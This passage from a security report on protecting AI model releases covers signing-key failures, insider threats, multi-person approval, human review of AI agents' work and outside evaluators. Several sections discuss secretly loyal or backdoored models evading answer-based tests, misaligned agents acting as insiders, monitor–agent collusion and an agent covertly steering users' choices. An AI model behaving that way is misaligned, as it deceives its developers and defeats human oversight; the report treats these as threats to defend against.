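Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

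Microsoft says in *Securing our future* (2025) that it has moved these signing keys into HSMs and now replaces them automatically. It has also moved one of its two signing services into protected virtual machines and is moving the other. These changes are sensible, although Microsoft can't be sure they close the route the hackers used.

An AI company's release keys should be easier to protect than Microsoft's key was. That key signed tokens automatically whenever people logged in, so nobody could have approved each one. A release key might sign a few times a week, which leaves time for several people to take part in each signing and for someone to check every signature against a list of planned releases.

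The two faults are still easy to repeat. Suppose a company has one key for approving models on its test servers and another for models that serve customers. The separation works only if the customer-facing servers reject the test key. Microsoft intended its keys to have separate uses, but its mail software didn't check which key had been used.

### XZ Utils: a hostile maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools maintained by volunteers. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system. The developers of both systems trusted XZ's maintainers to publish honest releases.

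Jia Tan, a dishonest maintainer of XZ Utils, helped run the project from 2022 to 2024, according to its authors file, which also mentions a "team behind him". CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* describes a long-term effort to gain that position. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first backdoor code to January 22, 2024, and the two releases containing it to February 24 and March 9.

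*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on vulnerable servers without logging in. Jia Tan signed both releases with his own key, which nobody had stolen, and the signatures correctly identified the person who made the files.

The discovery owed a lot to luck, since a more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Over several weeks, Andres Freund, a developer, noticed that logins on Debian's development version were using too much processing power and that a debugging tool was reporting odd errors. He investigated and published his findings on the oss-sec mailing list on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release.

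Debian returned to an older version of XZ, then stopped building new packages and began rebuilding existing ones. GitHub suspended the accounts of Jia Tan and the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, and restored Collin's on April 2. Collin moved the project back to his own website and reviewed the changes one by one in notes that Tukaani published.

Signatures helped users tell which XZ releases to distrust after the backdoor was found. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *XZ backdoor*, told them that he had created every release carrying his own signature. If an AI company gave each approver a personal key and one of them turned out to be working for someone else, investigators could likewise list every model that person had signed.

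*Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes review by several people and public logs of signatures. Such review might well have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor. The case for logs is weaker, because Jia Tan published the releases openly under a name everyone knew, and a log would have recorded them as normal.

A second reviewer helps only if that person is independent. *Wolves in the Repository* describes another contributor to XZ who had a new, little-used account and contributed nothing after the backdoor was discovered. The study could not establish whether this person was part of the attack. An AI company has the advantage of being able to confirm that two approvers are different people, but it can't be as sure that they have different loyalties.

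### Bybit: deceived signers

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. At least three people had to sign each transfer. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page from the supplier Safe{Wallet}.

On February 21, 2025, three of Bybit's six signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that the transaction gave North Korean hackers control of the wallet. Within 13 blocks, or under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace, they had taken $1.46 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

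Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that every signer had seen the correct destination and that the web address was genuine. Early explanations of the theft conflicted. Four days after it, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) described an attack on the signers' own devices. A day later, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), Bybit released an interim investigation that instead pointed to a developer's computer at Safe. The later account is probably right, since it came from investigators Bybit had brought in.

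The signers' hardware devices gave them a second chance to catch the switch, but they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the devices, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. They also had some warning from earlier thefts. Trail of Bits lists similar ones over the previous year at WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million).

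The transfers were on a public blockchain, so nobody had to search for evidence of the theft. Zhou was explaining the loss on a livestream two hours later. But the public record was not enough to recover the money. The closest equivalent for an AI company is making a model openly downloadable without approval, which would also be immediately visible to everyone and impossible to reverse.

Safe rebuilt its systems and restored its service in stages, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* advised signers to check a transaction's raw data, not just the web page. This is good advice but hard to follow, because raw transaction data is written for computers.

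Model approvers would have an easier job because they would only need to compare hashes. Suppose a tampered page displays the toy model's hash, 40, but sends 43 to an approver's signing device. If the device has its own screen, it will show 43, and an approver who got the correct hash from the evaluators through another channel will see the mismatch and refuse to sign.

The hash is only part of what they sign, however. A tampered page could leave the hash unchanged but replace "internal tests only" with "all paying customers". To reveal the change, the device would have to show the whole statement in plain words, which is a good reason to keep release statements short.

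### OpenAI's signing certificates

In spring 2026, two attacks on widely shared software reached OpenAI's signing systems less than two months apart. Both involved the certificates for OpenAI's apps, not its model weights.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that on March 31 an automated job that helped sign the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular code library. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the timing had probably kept the certificate from being stolen, but replaced it anyway. It blamed a configuration error in the job, which used a label that can point to different code over time instead of the hash of one exact version, and had no waiting period before accepting new packages.

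The second was part of a broader attack in May. Attackers altered 84 package files belonging to TanStack, another set of software libraries, according to The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI had been introducing stronger protections since the Axios incident but had not yet applied them to these two devices.

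In both cases OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no altered software or misuse of the certificates. This is the company's own account, but for Mac apps it is based partly on a record from outside OpenAI's systems. Apple notarizes these apps, which creates a record of the software submitted with OpenAI's certificates. OpenAI reviewed that record and recognized every entry. A release log would let an AI company make the same check after a suspected theft of its model-signing key.

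Apple's notarization check also let OpenAI delay revoking the certificates. Revoking them immediately could have stopped genuine copies of ChatGPT from opening on first launch, so OpenAI gave Mac users about a month to update. It had arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificates. A thief could still have signed a fake app, but Macs would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

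A company whose servers rely on a signature alone would have no such grace period. If its signing key were stolen, it would have to either revoke the key, which would make its servers reject its genuine models, or keep trusting the key and risk accepting a thief's model. It could resolve this sooner by keeping a spare key ready and practicing the switch.

A hardware security module (HSM) would keep a release key out of code repositories, where malware on an employee's computer can find it. An HSM would not have fully solved the Axios problem, because malicious code running inside an authorized signing job can request a signature from the HSM. Requiring a person to approve each release on a separate device would protect against such code as well.

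### Who noticed

In the three cases where the attackers wanted to stay hidden, someone other than the signer found the problem. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor after seeing an intruder in its network, the State Department found Storm-0558 after noticing odd mailbox activity, and Freund found the XZ backdoor after noticing slow logins. None of them was alerted by a failed signature check. DigiNotar's false certificate also came to light through a user.

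Outsiders would have a harder time detecting a compromise of an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because they can see its answers but not the machines, files or access records. The State Department's experience suggests that seeing such records matters a great deal, since the victims without the extra log had little chance of noticing anything. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs by default at no extra charge.

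Investigators also need old records. Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the Board could establish. After SolarWinds, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) found that investigators could collect only limited evidence because agencies had preserved different amounts of data. An AI company might not discover a bad release for a year, so it should keep its approval and access records for at least several years.

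### Which controls would have helped

The table compares four controls that an AI company might adopt. The only new one is an independent display, a separate screen that shows signers what they are about to sign.

| Case | Threshold | Log | Reproducible build | Independent display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No effect, because signers would have approved the altered file | No effect, because the entry would have looked normal | Prevented, if someone compared builds before release | No effect, because it would have shown the altered file's real hash |
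| Storm-0558 | Possibly prevented, if separate machines held shares of the key | Exposed, if Microsoft compared tokens in use with those it had issued | No effect | No effect |
| XZ Utils | Possibly prevented, if a second maintainer examined each release | No effect, because the releases were already public | Partly exposed | No effect |
| Bybit | No effect, because three people did sign | Exposed, but too late | No effect on the transaction itself | Prevented, if signers read it |

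The entry for XZ and reproducible builds reads "partly" because a rebuild could have revealed only part of the backdoor. Freund reported that one part existed only in the release files, so anyone who rebuilt them from the public repository would have found a difference. Other parts were in the repository itself, so a rebuild would have reproduced them.

The "prevented" entries are also somewhat optimistic. The intruders at SolarWinds had more than a year to explore its systems and might have found a second build environment if one had existed. Bybit's signers had a device they could have checked but didn't use it properly.

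However, the table probably makes signing look worse than it is, because these cases became famous when attackers got past the signatures. If an intruder swaps a file on a download server and customers' computers reject it, the attempt rarely leads to an official report. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often signing fails, although they are good evidence of how it fails.

The independent display looks like the best value for an AI company because it costs little and approvers sign rarely enough to use it carefully. Reproducible builds are the only control in the table that addresses the SolarWinds problem, but they are much harder to apply to models.

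### Rebuilding a model

Stolen keys and deceived signers threaten a model release just as they threatened Microsoft and Bybit, since neither attack depended on what was being signed. The comparison with SolarWinds and XZ is weaker because software companies can check a finished program against human-readable source code, and model weights have no such source.

Even for software, this check is less common than it sounds. Soon after the SolarWinds attack, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation wrote that "almost all software today is not reproducible", in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. He expected companies that keep their code private to take longest to change. SolarWinds now removes timestamps and other details that vary between builds, but the Microsoft installer files it sends to customers still can't be reproduced exactly, so the company compares the parts inside them instead.

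A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, training program and settings. Rerunning the training from these would rarely give identical weights, partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Large training runs spread their sums over thousands of chips, and the order can vary from run to run.

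Each difference is tiny, but training builds on earlier results, so differences can grow. Any difference also changes the hash, so an auditor whose repeat run doesn't match can't tell whether someone tampered with the model or the chips added numbers in a different order. Accepting small differences would solve that problem, but a tolerance wide enough for rounding might also let through a deliberate change.

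Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, though this usually slows training. If they did, and somebody paid for a second training run, matching hashes from the two runs would be strong evidence that nobody had altered the weights between training and signing. Comparing the hashes would detect an attack like the one on SolarWinds but not one like XZ, because a second run on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

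Once Freund was suspicious, he could also take the XZ release apart, which nobody can yet do with weights. The first clue would be harder to find too. XZ's backdoor slowed logins by giving the computer extra work, but changing the numbers in a model's weights doesn't slow it down, since the computer does the same calculations with different numbers.

Rebuilding works much better for the steps after training, such as rounding the weights, converting them to another format or merging in an adapter. These steps take little compute, and engineers can make them exactly repeatable. Rounding the toy model's weights, for example, gave 12, 8, 30 and 4, which hash to 37. If two teams do the rounding separately, no one person can access both teams' machines, and both teams get 37, then an intruder on one team's machine hasn't changed the result. If the hashes differ, nobody should sign until they know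 why. The programs that serve the model and filter its answers are ordinary software, so the company can rebuild them the same way.

Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. A company can afford to repeat a short run on a few chips, and its engineers have a reasonable chance of getting exactly the same result. Nobody can realistically check the original training run by repeating it. A company can at least minimize what goes unchecked by signing the checkpoint as soon as training ends and requiring every later version to trace back to it through steps that a second team has repeated.

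## Insiders, executives and careless approval

Most of the attackers in those cases had to break in. An employee already has a working account, and may hold a release key or manage someone who does. Requiring several approvals mostly defends against such people, though it works much better against some than others. It also depends on approvers looking at what they approve, which they often fail to do.

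### Who the insiders are

Banerjee and Aarne say an employee might tamper with a model for ideological reasons, out of a grudge, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. They consider such attacks moderately likely, though less likely than attacks by foreign states. Insiders risk prosecution, but the law has gaps. US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether computer crime law covers employees who corrupt a model using access their job gives them.

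An insider's rank matters as well as their motive. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with the training data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a newer kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, as an insider threat.

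| Insider | What a second approver changes | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a grudge | The engineer can't release or swap a model alone | Damage that happens before approval, such as corrupted training data |
| Employee with a cause | The same | A colleague who shares the cause |
| Recruited agent | The foreign service has to recruit or deceive a second person | A service with the time and money to do so |
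| Chief executive | Somebody else has to take part, and will know | Approvers who are afraid to refuse |
| Misaligned AI agent | The agent can't complete a release without people | People who approve whatever it proposes |

Corrupted training data is a serious gap because employees are well placed to corrupt it. Much of the data for the later stages of training is private, so outsiders can rarely tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several people to authorize any change to a dataset or its filters, long before anyone asks for a release. They also suggest dividing the filtering work between teams so that few employees understand all of it, though they admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in those few.

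### When the insider runs the company

Senior leaders can often override security controls, and they can present unusual access as a business need. They may also influence the people who review their decisions. Banerjee and Aarne therefore single out executives for scrutiny. They worry most that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could tempt an executive to make a very powerful model serve them personally.

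Their evidence is by analogy to Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. These cases are little help in estimating how likely an AI executive is to do the same, but the Volkswagen case is useful for judging a signing rule. The company sold cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A number of engineers worked on this, and the fraud went on for years. A rule that requires three signatures protects against a dishonest executive only if the executive would have trouble finding three people to go along.

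Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic already make the final decision on a release, so an executive with bad intentions might have little to override. Requiring signatures would still help, because an executive without enough of them would have to press the key holders to sign or order an engineer to turn off the check. Either way, someone else would find out and could object or report it. This protection is modest, and it is weakest in a company whose staff strongly believe in their leader.

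### Models loyal to one person

An executive or a foreign government might go beyond a single bad release and try to make models secretly loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes models that advance one actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. According to the paper, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open models, and these evade tests that examine only a model's answers.

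Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a sophisticated secret loyalty from a basic backdoor, which waits for a particular trigger. A model with such a loyalty would look for opportunities by itself and adapt its behavior to avoid detection. They call this the most severe long-term threat to AI integrity, although they think current models lack the abilities it requires.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could do this reliably. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares planted loyalties with hidden goals that a model picks up by accident, and several of its points favor the defenders:

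- The attacker has to give the model one specific goal and be confident that it worked, which is a version of the alignment problem that AI companies haven't solved for themselves.
- Somebody has to change the data, code or weights, and this leaves traces in logs.
- Insiders have careers and freedom to lose, so the prospect of getting caught can deter them.
- Auditors can test for loyalty to a fairly short list of people and organizations.
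- The model may need a way to recognize its master, and auditors could exploit this by impersonating that person.

The same essay warns that an attacker who knows the company's audits can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Some attackers might also accept a 90% risk of losing control of an AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence, so the difficulty of the task wouldn't deter them.

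Loyalty could also arise without an attacker. The essay suggests something like this may have happened when Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. If accidental loyalties are common, a company that finds one will find it harder to show that somebody planted it.

A simple loyalty that affects a few topics therefore seems feasible now. A model that schemes for its master across many situations is much more speculative, but the consequences would be bad enough to justify precautions that take little effort. Release signatures would not prevent either, because approvers would sign a secretly loyal model in good faith, just as they would a backdoored one. The essay proposes earlier safeguards, including sign-off by several people on changes to the training pipeline. Signed records of those changes would also make the traces harder to erase. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that buyers get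 models from several developers and have them check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all.

### Why two signers may count as one

Suppose two approvers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that their manager badly wants the release and presses them, and that each approver under pressure has a 90% chance of signing. If both report to the same manager, the calculation is:

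- Under pressure: 0.05 × 0.9² = 4.05%
- Without pressure: 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.95%

The total is 5%, and most of it comes from the manager. If the approvers have separate managers who act independently, each approver has a 14% chance of signing, and the chance that both sign is about 2%.

| Approvers who must all sign | Chance that they approve the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Two, without pressure | 1.0% |
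| Two, with the same manager | 5.0% |
| Three, with the same manager | 3.7% |
| Two, with separate managers | 2.0% |

The inputs are invented, but in this example two approvers with separate managers do better than three with the same manager. Who the approvers report to can therefore matter more than how many of them sign. The same reasoning applies to the 3-of-5 rule, because the 0.12% figure was also calculated on the assumption that the holders are independent.

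A manager can pressure approvers without threatening them, for example by mentioning a competitor's launch date or approving promotions for people who are "easy to work with". Approvers may also own shares in the company, which gives them all a reason to want the release, whoever manages them.

Giving release approvers separate managers helps only up to the level where their reporting lines meet, which in most companies is the chief executive. Internal auditors face a similar problem, so they usually report to a committee of the board, and the executives they examine can't easily dismiss them. An AI company could have at least one release approver report to a board committee too, though this would work less well if the chief executive had chosen the board.

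### Rotation, vetting and the right to refuse

Rotating approvers, as NIST advises, makes collusion harder to arrange. Suppose a dishonest engineer has one accomplice among ten possible second approvers. If the engineer chooses whom to ask, the control fails every time. If software draws one of the ten at random and the draw is final, it fails 10% of the time. However, rotation requires more people who can sign, which gives an outside attacker more accounts to try.

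The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns one of five sensitivity levels to every job, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. Employees at all levels fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Obligations then increase with the level:

| Level | Additional obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
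| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel, and acknowledging the two-person rule |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of weights, and restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. These checks are aimed mainly at recruited agents and would do little about an executive who has no foreign ties but wants more power. Companies may also adopt them late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies falls short of security level 5, and expects that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

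Monitoring could also make it harder to refuse a release. The NIST guidance notes that some insider crimes follow a period of disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues, and that personnel records can help to spot these signs. An approver who keeps refusing releases and arguing with managers might look the same. The guidance calls for lawyers to take part, mainly because of privacy. A company that uses such monitoring should also make sure that a refusal never counts as a warning sign.

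Legal protection for approvers is incomplete. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of frontier AI from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger. The law may not protect someone who declines to sign without giving a reason.

Threshold rules have a weakness because the enforcement point counts only approval signatures, not refusals. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvers can release the model after the other two refuse, perhaps without knowing that anyone objected. If approvers also signed their refusals and gave reasons, the other approvers and the board could read them before the release.

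### How often people approve without checking

Honest approvers who are free to refuse can still miss a problem. Psychologists and doctors have studied this for longer than AI companies have.

Approvers can miss problems because problems are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A release approver who has seen 50 good models in a row may likewise be more likely to miss a bad one.

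Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own judgment. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions also lowered the most experienced group's accuracy, from 82% to about 46%.

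Frequent warnings cause a third problem, alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the alerts were often irrelevant, but people who see irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss later ones.

None of these people were approving AI models. Release approvers have more time and make fewer decisions, so they may do better. But they usually depend on somebody else's summary of the tests, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram.

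There is less evidence from AI companies, but it points the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at these companies oversee AI agents. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Automated filters choose which ones people see, so reading so few isn't necessarily careless, but it does mean that people depend heavily on the filters.

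Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear.

They propose planting deliberate flaws and counting how many get through. US airport security already does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyze samples whose correct results they don't know. An AI company could likewise give its approvers a flawed proposal occasionally and record whether they reject it. Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability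 standards for reviewers as future work.

Tests with planted flaws would probably overstate how careful approvers are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. A small number of tests would also make the results unreliable. If a company plants three flaws a year, an approver with a 50% chance of catching each one has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. The tests would still be worth running, because approvers who know that some proposals are fake have a reason to read them all.

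### What a signer should see

An approval means more if the signer has evidence that could have led to a refusal. For each model version, that would include:

- The hash of the complete manifest, with confirmation from the evaluators that they tested that version.
- Everything that has changed since the last approved version, including prompts, filters and tools.
- Test results next to limits that the company set before testing, and a list of tests it skipped.
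- Objections from testers and from approvers who refused.
- The intended behavior, the audience and the permitted uses.
- Some of the model's raw answers, from a sample that the team requesting approval didn't select.
- A note of which parts of the file an AI system wrote or summarized.

The last two items are becoming more important. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents now generate test data and summarize the findings of evaluations, so an approver may be reading one model's summary of tests that another model designed. Reading some of the raw answers gives the approver something to compare the summary with, though it won't reveal everything the summary left out.

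The file should also be short enough to read. If it runs to 300 pages, each approver may assume that the others have read the difficult parts. A company could avoid this by making each approver responsible for a different question, such as whether the tests were adequate or whether the filters are in place for this audience. The signed statement would then record who vouched for what. However, only one person would examine each question closely, so the most important question probably needs two approvers.

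### Code that AI wrote and reviewed

In 2025, to keep engineers productive under stricter review rules, Anthropic had Claude help review routine code changes, including small updates to changes that colleagues had already approved. Using Claude for these small updates seems sensible, since people tend to get bored and review them badly.

By November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. If Claude also reviews a change, the author and the reviewer may have the same blind spots, much as two approvers with the same manager feel the same pressure. Pistillo and colleagues mention shared blind spots as a risk for AI monitors, along with collusion between a monitor and an agent. A model from a different developer would be a more independent reviewer, though companies may hesitate to show their code to a competitor's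 model.

A release rule depends on the software that checks approvals. If an AI system writes a change to that software and another copy of the system reviews it, the protection against releasing an unapproved model relies on a model. People should read these changes in full, and there should be few enough of them to make this practical.

AI developers will face pressure to reduce human review, because each remaining human step looks more like a delay as the rest of the work speeds up. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task and people supervise and approve the result.

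Public sources suggest that people still make the major decisions, including whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it is unclear which decisions companies will reserve for people, no matter how capable AI agents become. They propose that companies publish a list of these decisions and report any case in which an agent makes one.

People also need to be able to act on what they see. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. This delay is another reason to let one person stop a model without anyone else's approval.

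### Proof that a person was there

Approval rules usually treat a valid signature as evidence that a person agreed, even though build servers have signed software automatically for years. Companies could at least tell which keys belonged to machines. AI agents make this harder to tell because they often work through an employee's account. If programs running in that account can use the employee's release key, its signature no longer shows whether the employee or an agent made the decision. Even a well-behaved agent might sign because it reasonably concluded that its user wanted the release.

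A company can reduce the ambiguity by keeping release keys on separate devices that sign only when someone touches them. Physical security keys, which Anthropic requires for access to weights, can work this way. Under WebAuthn, the web login standard that such keys use, the signed reply includes a marker showing that somebody touched the device and another showing whether the device also checked a PIN or fingerprint. Since the signature covers both markers, the server can reject a reply that lacks them.

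For a release, the device would sign the hash of the approval statement together with the markers. The enforcement point would need to check that both are present and that the key belongs to a type of device whose keys cannot be exported. Otherwise, a program with a copy of the key could produce the same reply.

| Evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Signature from a key in software | Some program or person with access to the key signed this statement |
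| Touch on a device | Somebody was at the device |
| PIN or fingerprint | That person was probably the approver |
| The statement on the device's own screen | The approver had a chance to read what they were signing |

None of this shows that the approver read the statement, as the theft from Bybit demonstrated. Employees who touch the same device to log in twenty times a day may also touch it to approve a release with as little thought. A separate device for releases would make approval feel different from logging in, and it costs very little compared with training a model.

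The requirement also limits how many approvals a company can ask for, because people can't touch a device thousands of times a day and still think about each decision. So the company has to choose which decisions need a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but hasn't said which.

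## Giving regulators and outside evaluators a role in release

A company's own approvers depend on it for their salaries, and they usually all report, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive. An executive would find it harder to pressure a government agency or an independent evaluator. Outsiders now have some access to leading AI companies, but none of these companies appears to have a server that blocks a release unless an outsider approves it.

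### Four roles, from weakest to strongest

| Role | What the outsider can do | What exists | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a log | Notice an unapproved release | Apple's log of server software, and WhatsApp's log of software and model hashes | A log that includes the approvers' signatures |
| Receiving signed evidence | Check that the tests covered the released version, and object if they did not | Reports to regulators, and evaluators working inside companies | Test results signed together with the model's hash |
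| Co-signing a release | Block it by refusing to sign | No public example for a frontier model | A required signature from an evaluator or agency |
| Holding a key the model needs to run | Stop the model even after release | No public example for a frontier model | Chips that need a license to operate |

Co-signing gives an outside evaluator the largest increase in power. An evaluator who only receives evidence can object, but the company can still release the model. If a co-signer refuses, the servers never get a valid approval. A key holder has even more power, because if the key must be renewed every month, the holder can shut the model down by refusing to renew it.

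Outsiders already take part in signing in other fields. The crypto officers who activate the internet's root key don't work for ICANN, and Cloudflare signs each hash that Meta submits for WhatsApp. But the officers check that staff follow the procedure, and Cloudflare checks that entries are in order. The hard part of co-signing a model would be deciding whether it is safe, which neither of them has to do.

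### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the current laws. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the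 model closely resembles one already shown to be safe. It must keep its records for ten years. The code also includes insiders among the attackers a developer must guard against, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out the insiders with the most access.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by its own staff. The company must also publish a report on each new model before or at launch, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

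New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
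| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside approval before releasing a frontier model | No | No | No |
| Cryptographic signature on weights or approval | No | No | No |

The AI Act will require companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to sign a declaration that the system complies with the law, but an ink signature is enough. Some high-risk products also need an outside assessment before sale, so the EU has accepted the principle of outside approval but has not applied it to frontier models.

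Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only after finding a problem. Such an order works for a model on the developer's servers but not for open weights.

A company with signed approvals could use them to show that it followed its published framework. But none of the three laws gives it much reason to build a signing system, since an ordinary document would be enough.

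### METR at Anthropic

Companies have gone further than the law in letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun to get "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator can see that confidential evidence and publish a conclusion.

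EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

METR's reports from November show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's own report would not have learned that an outsider with access to private data disagreed about the threshold.

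The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

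Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges doubts that people with such ties would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

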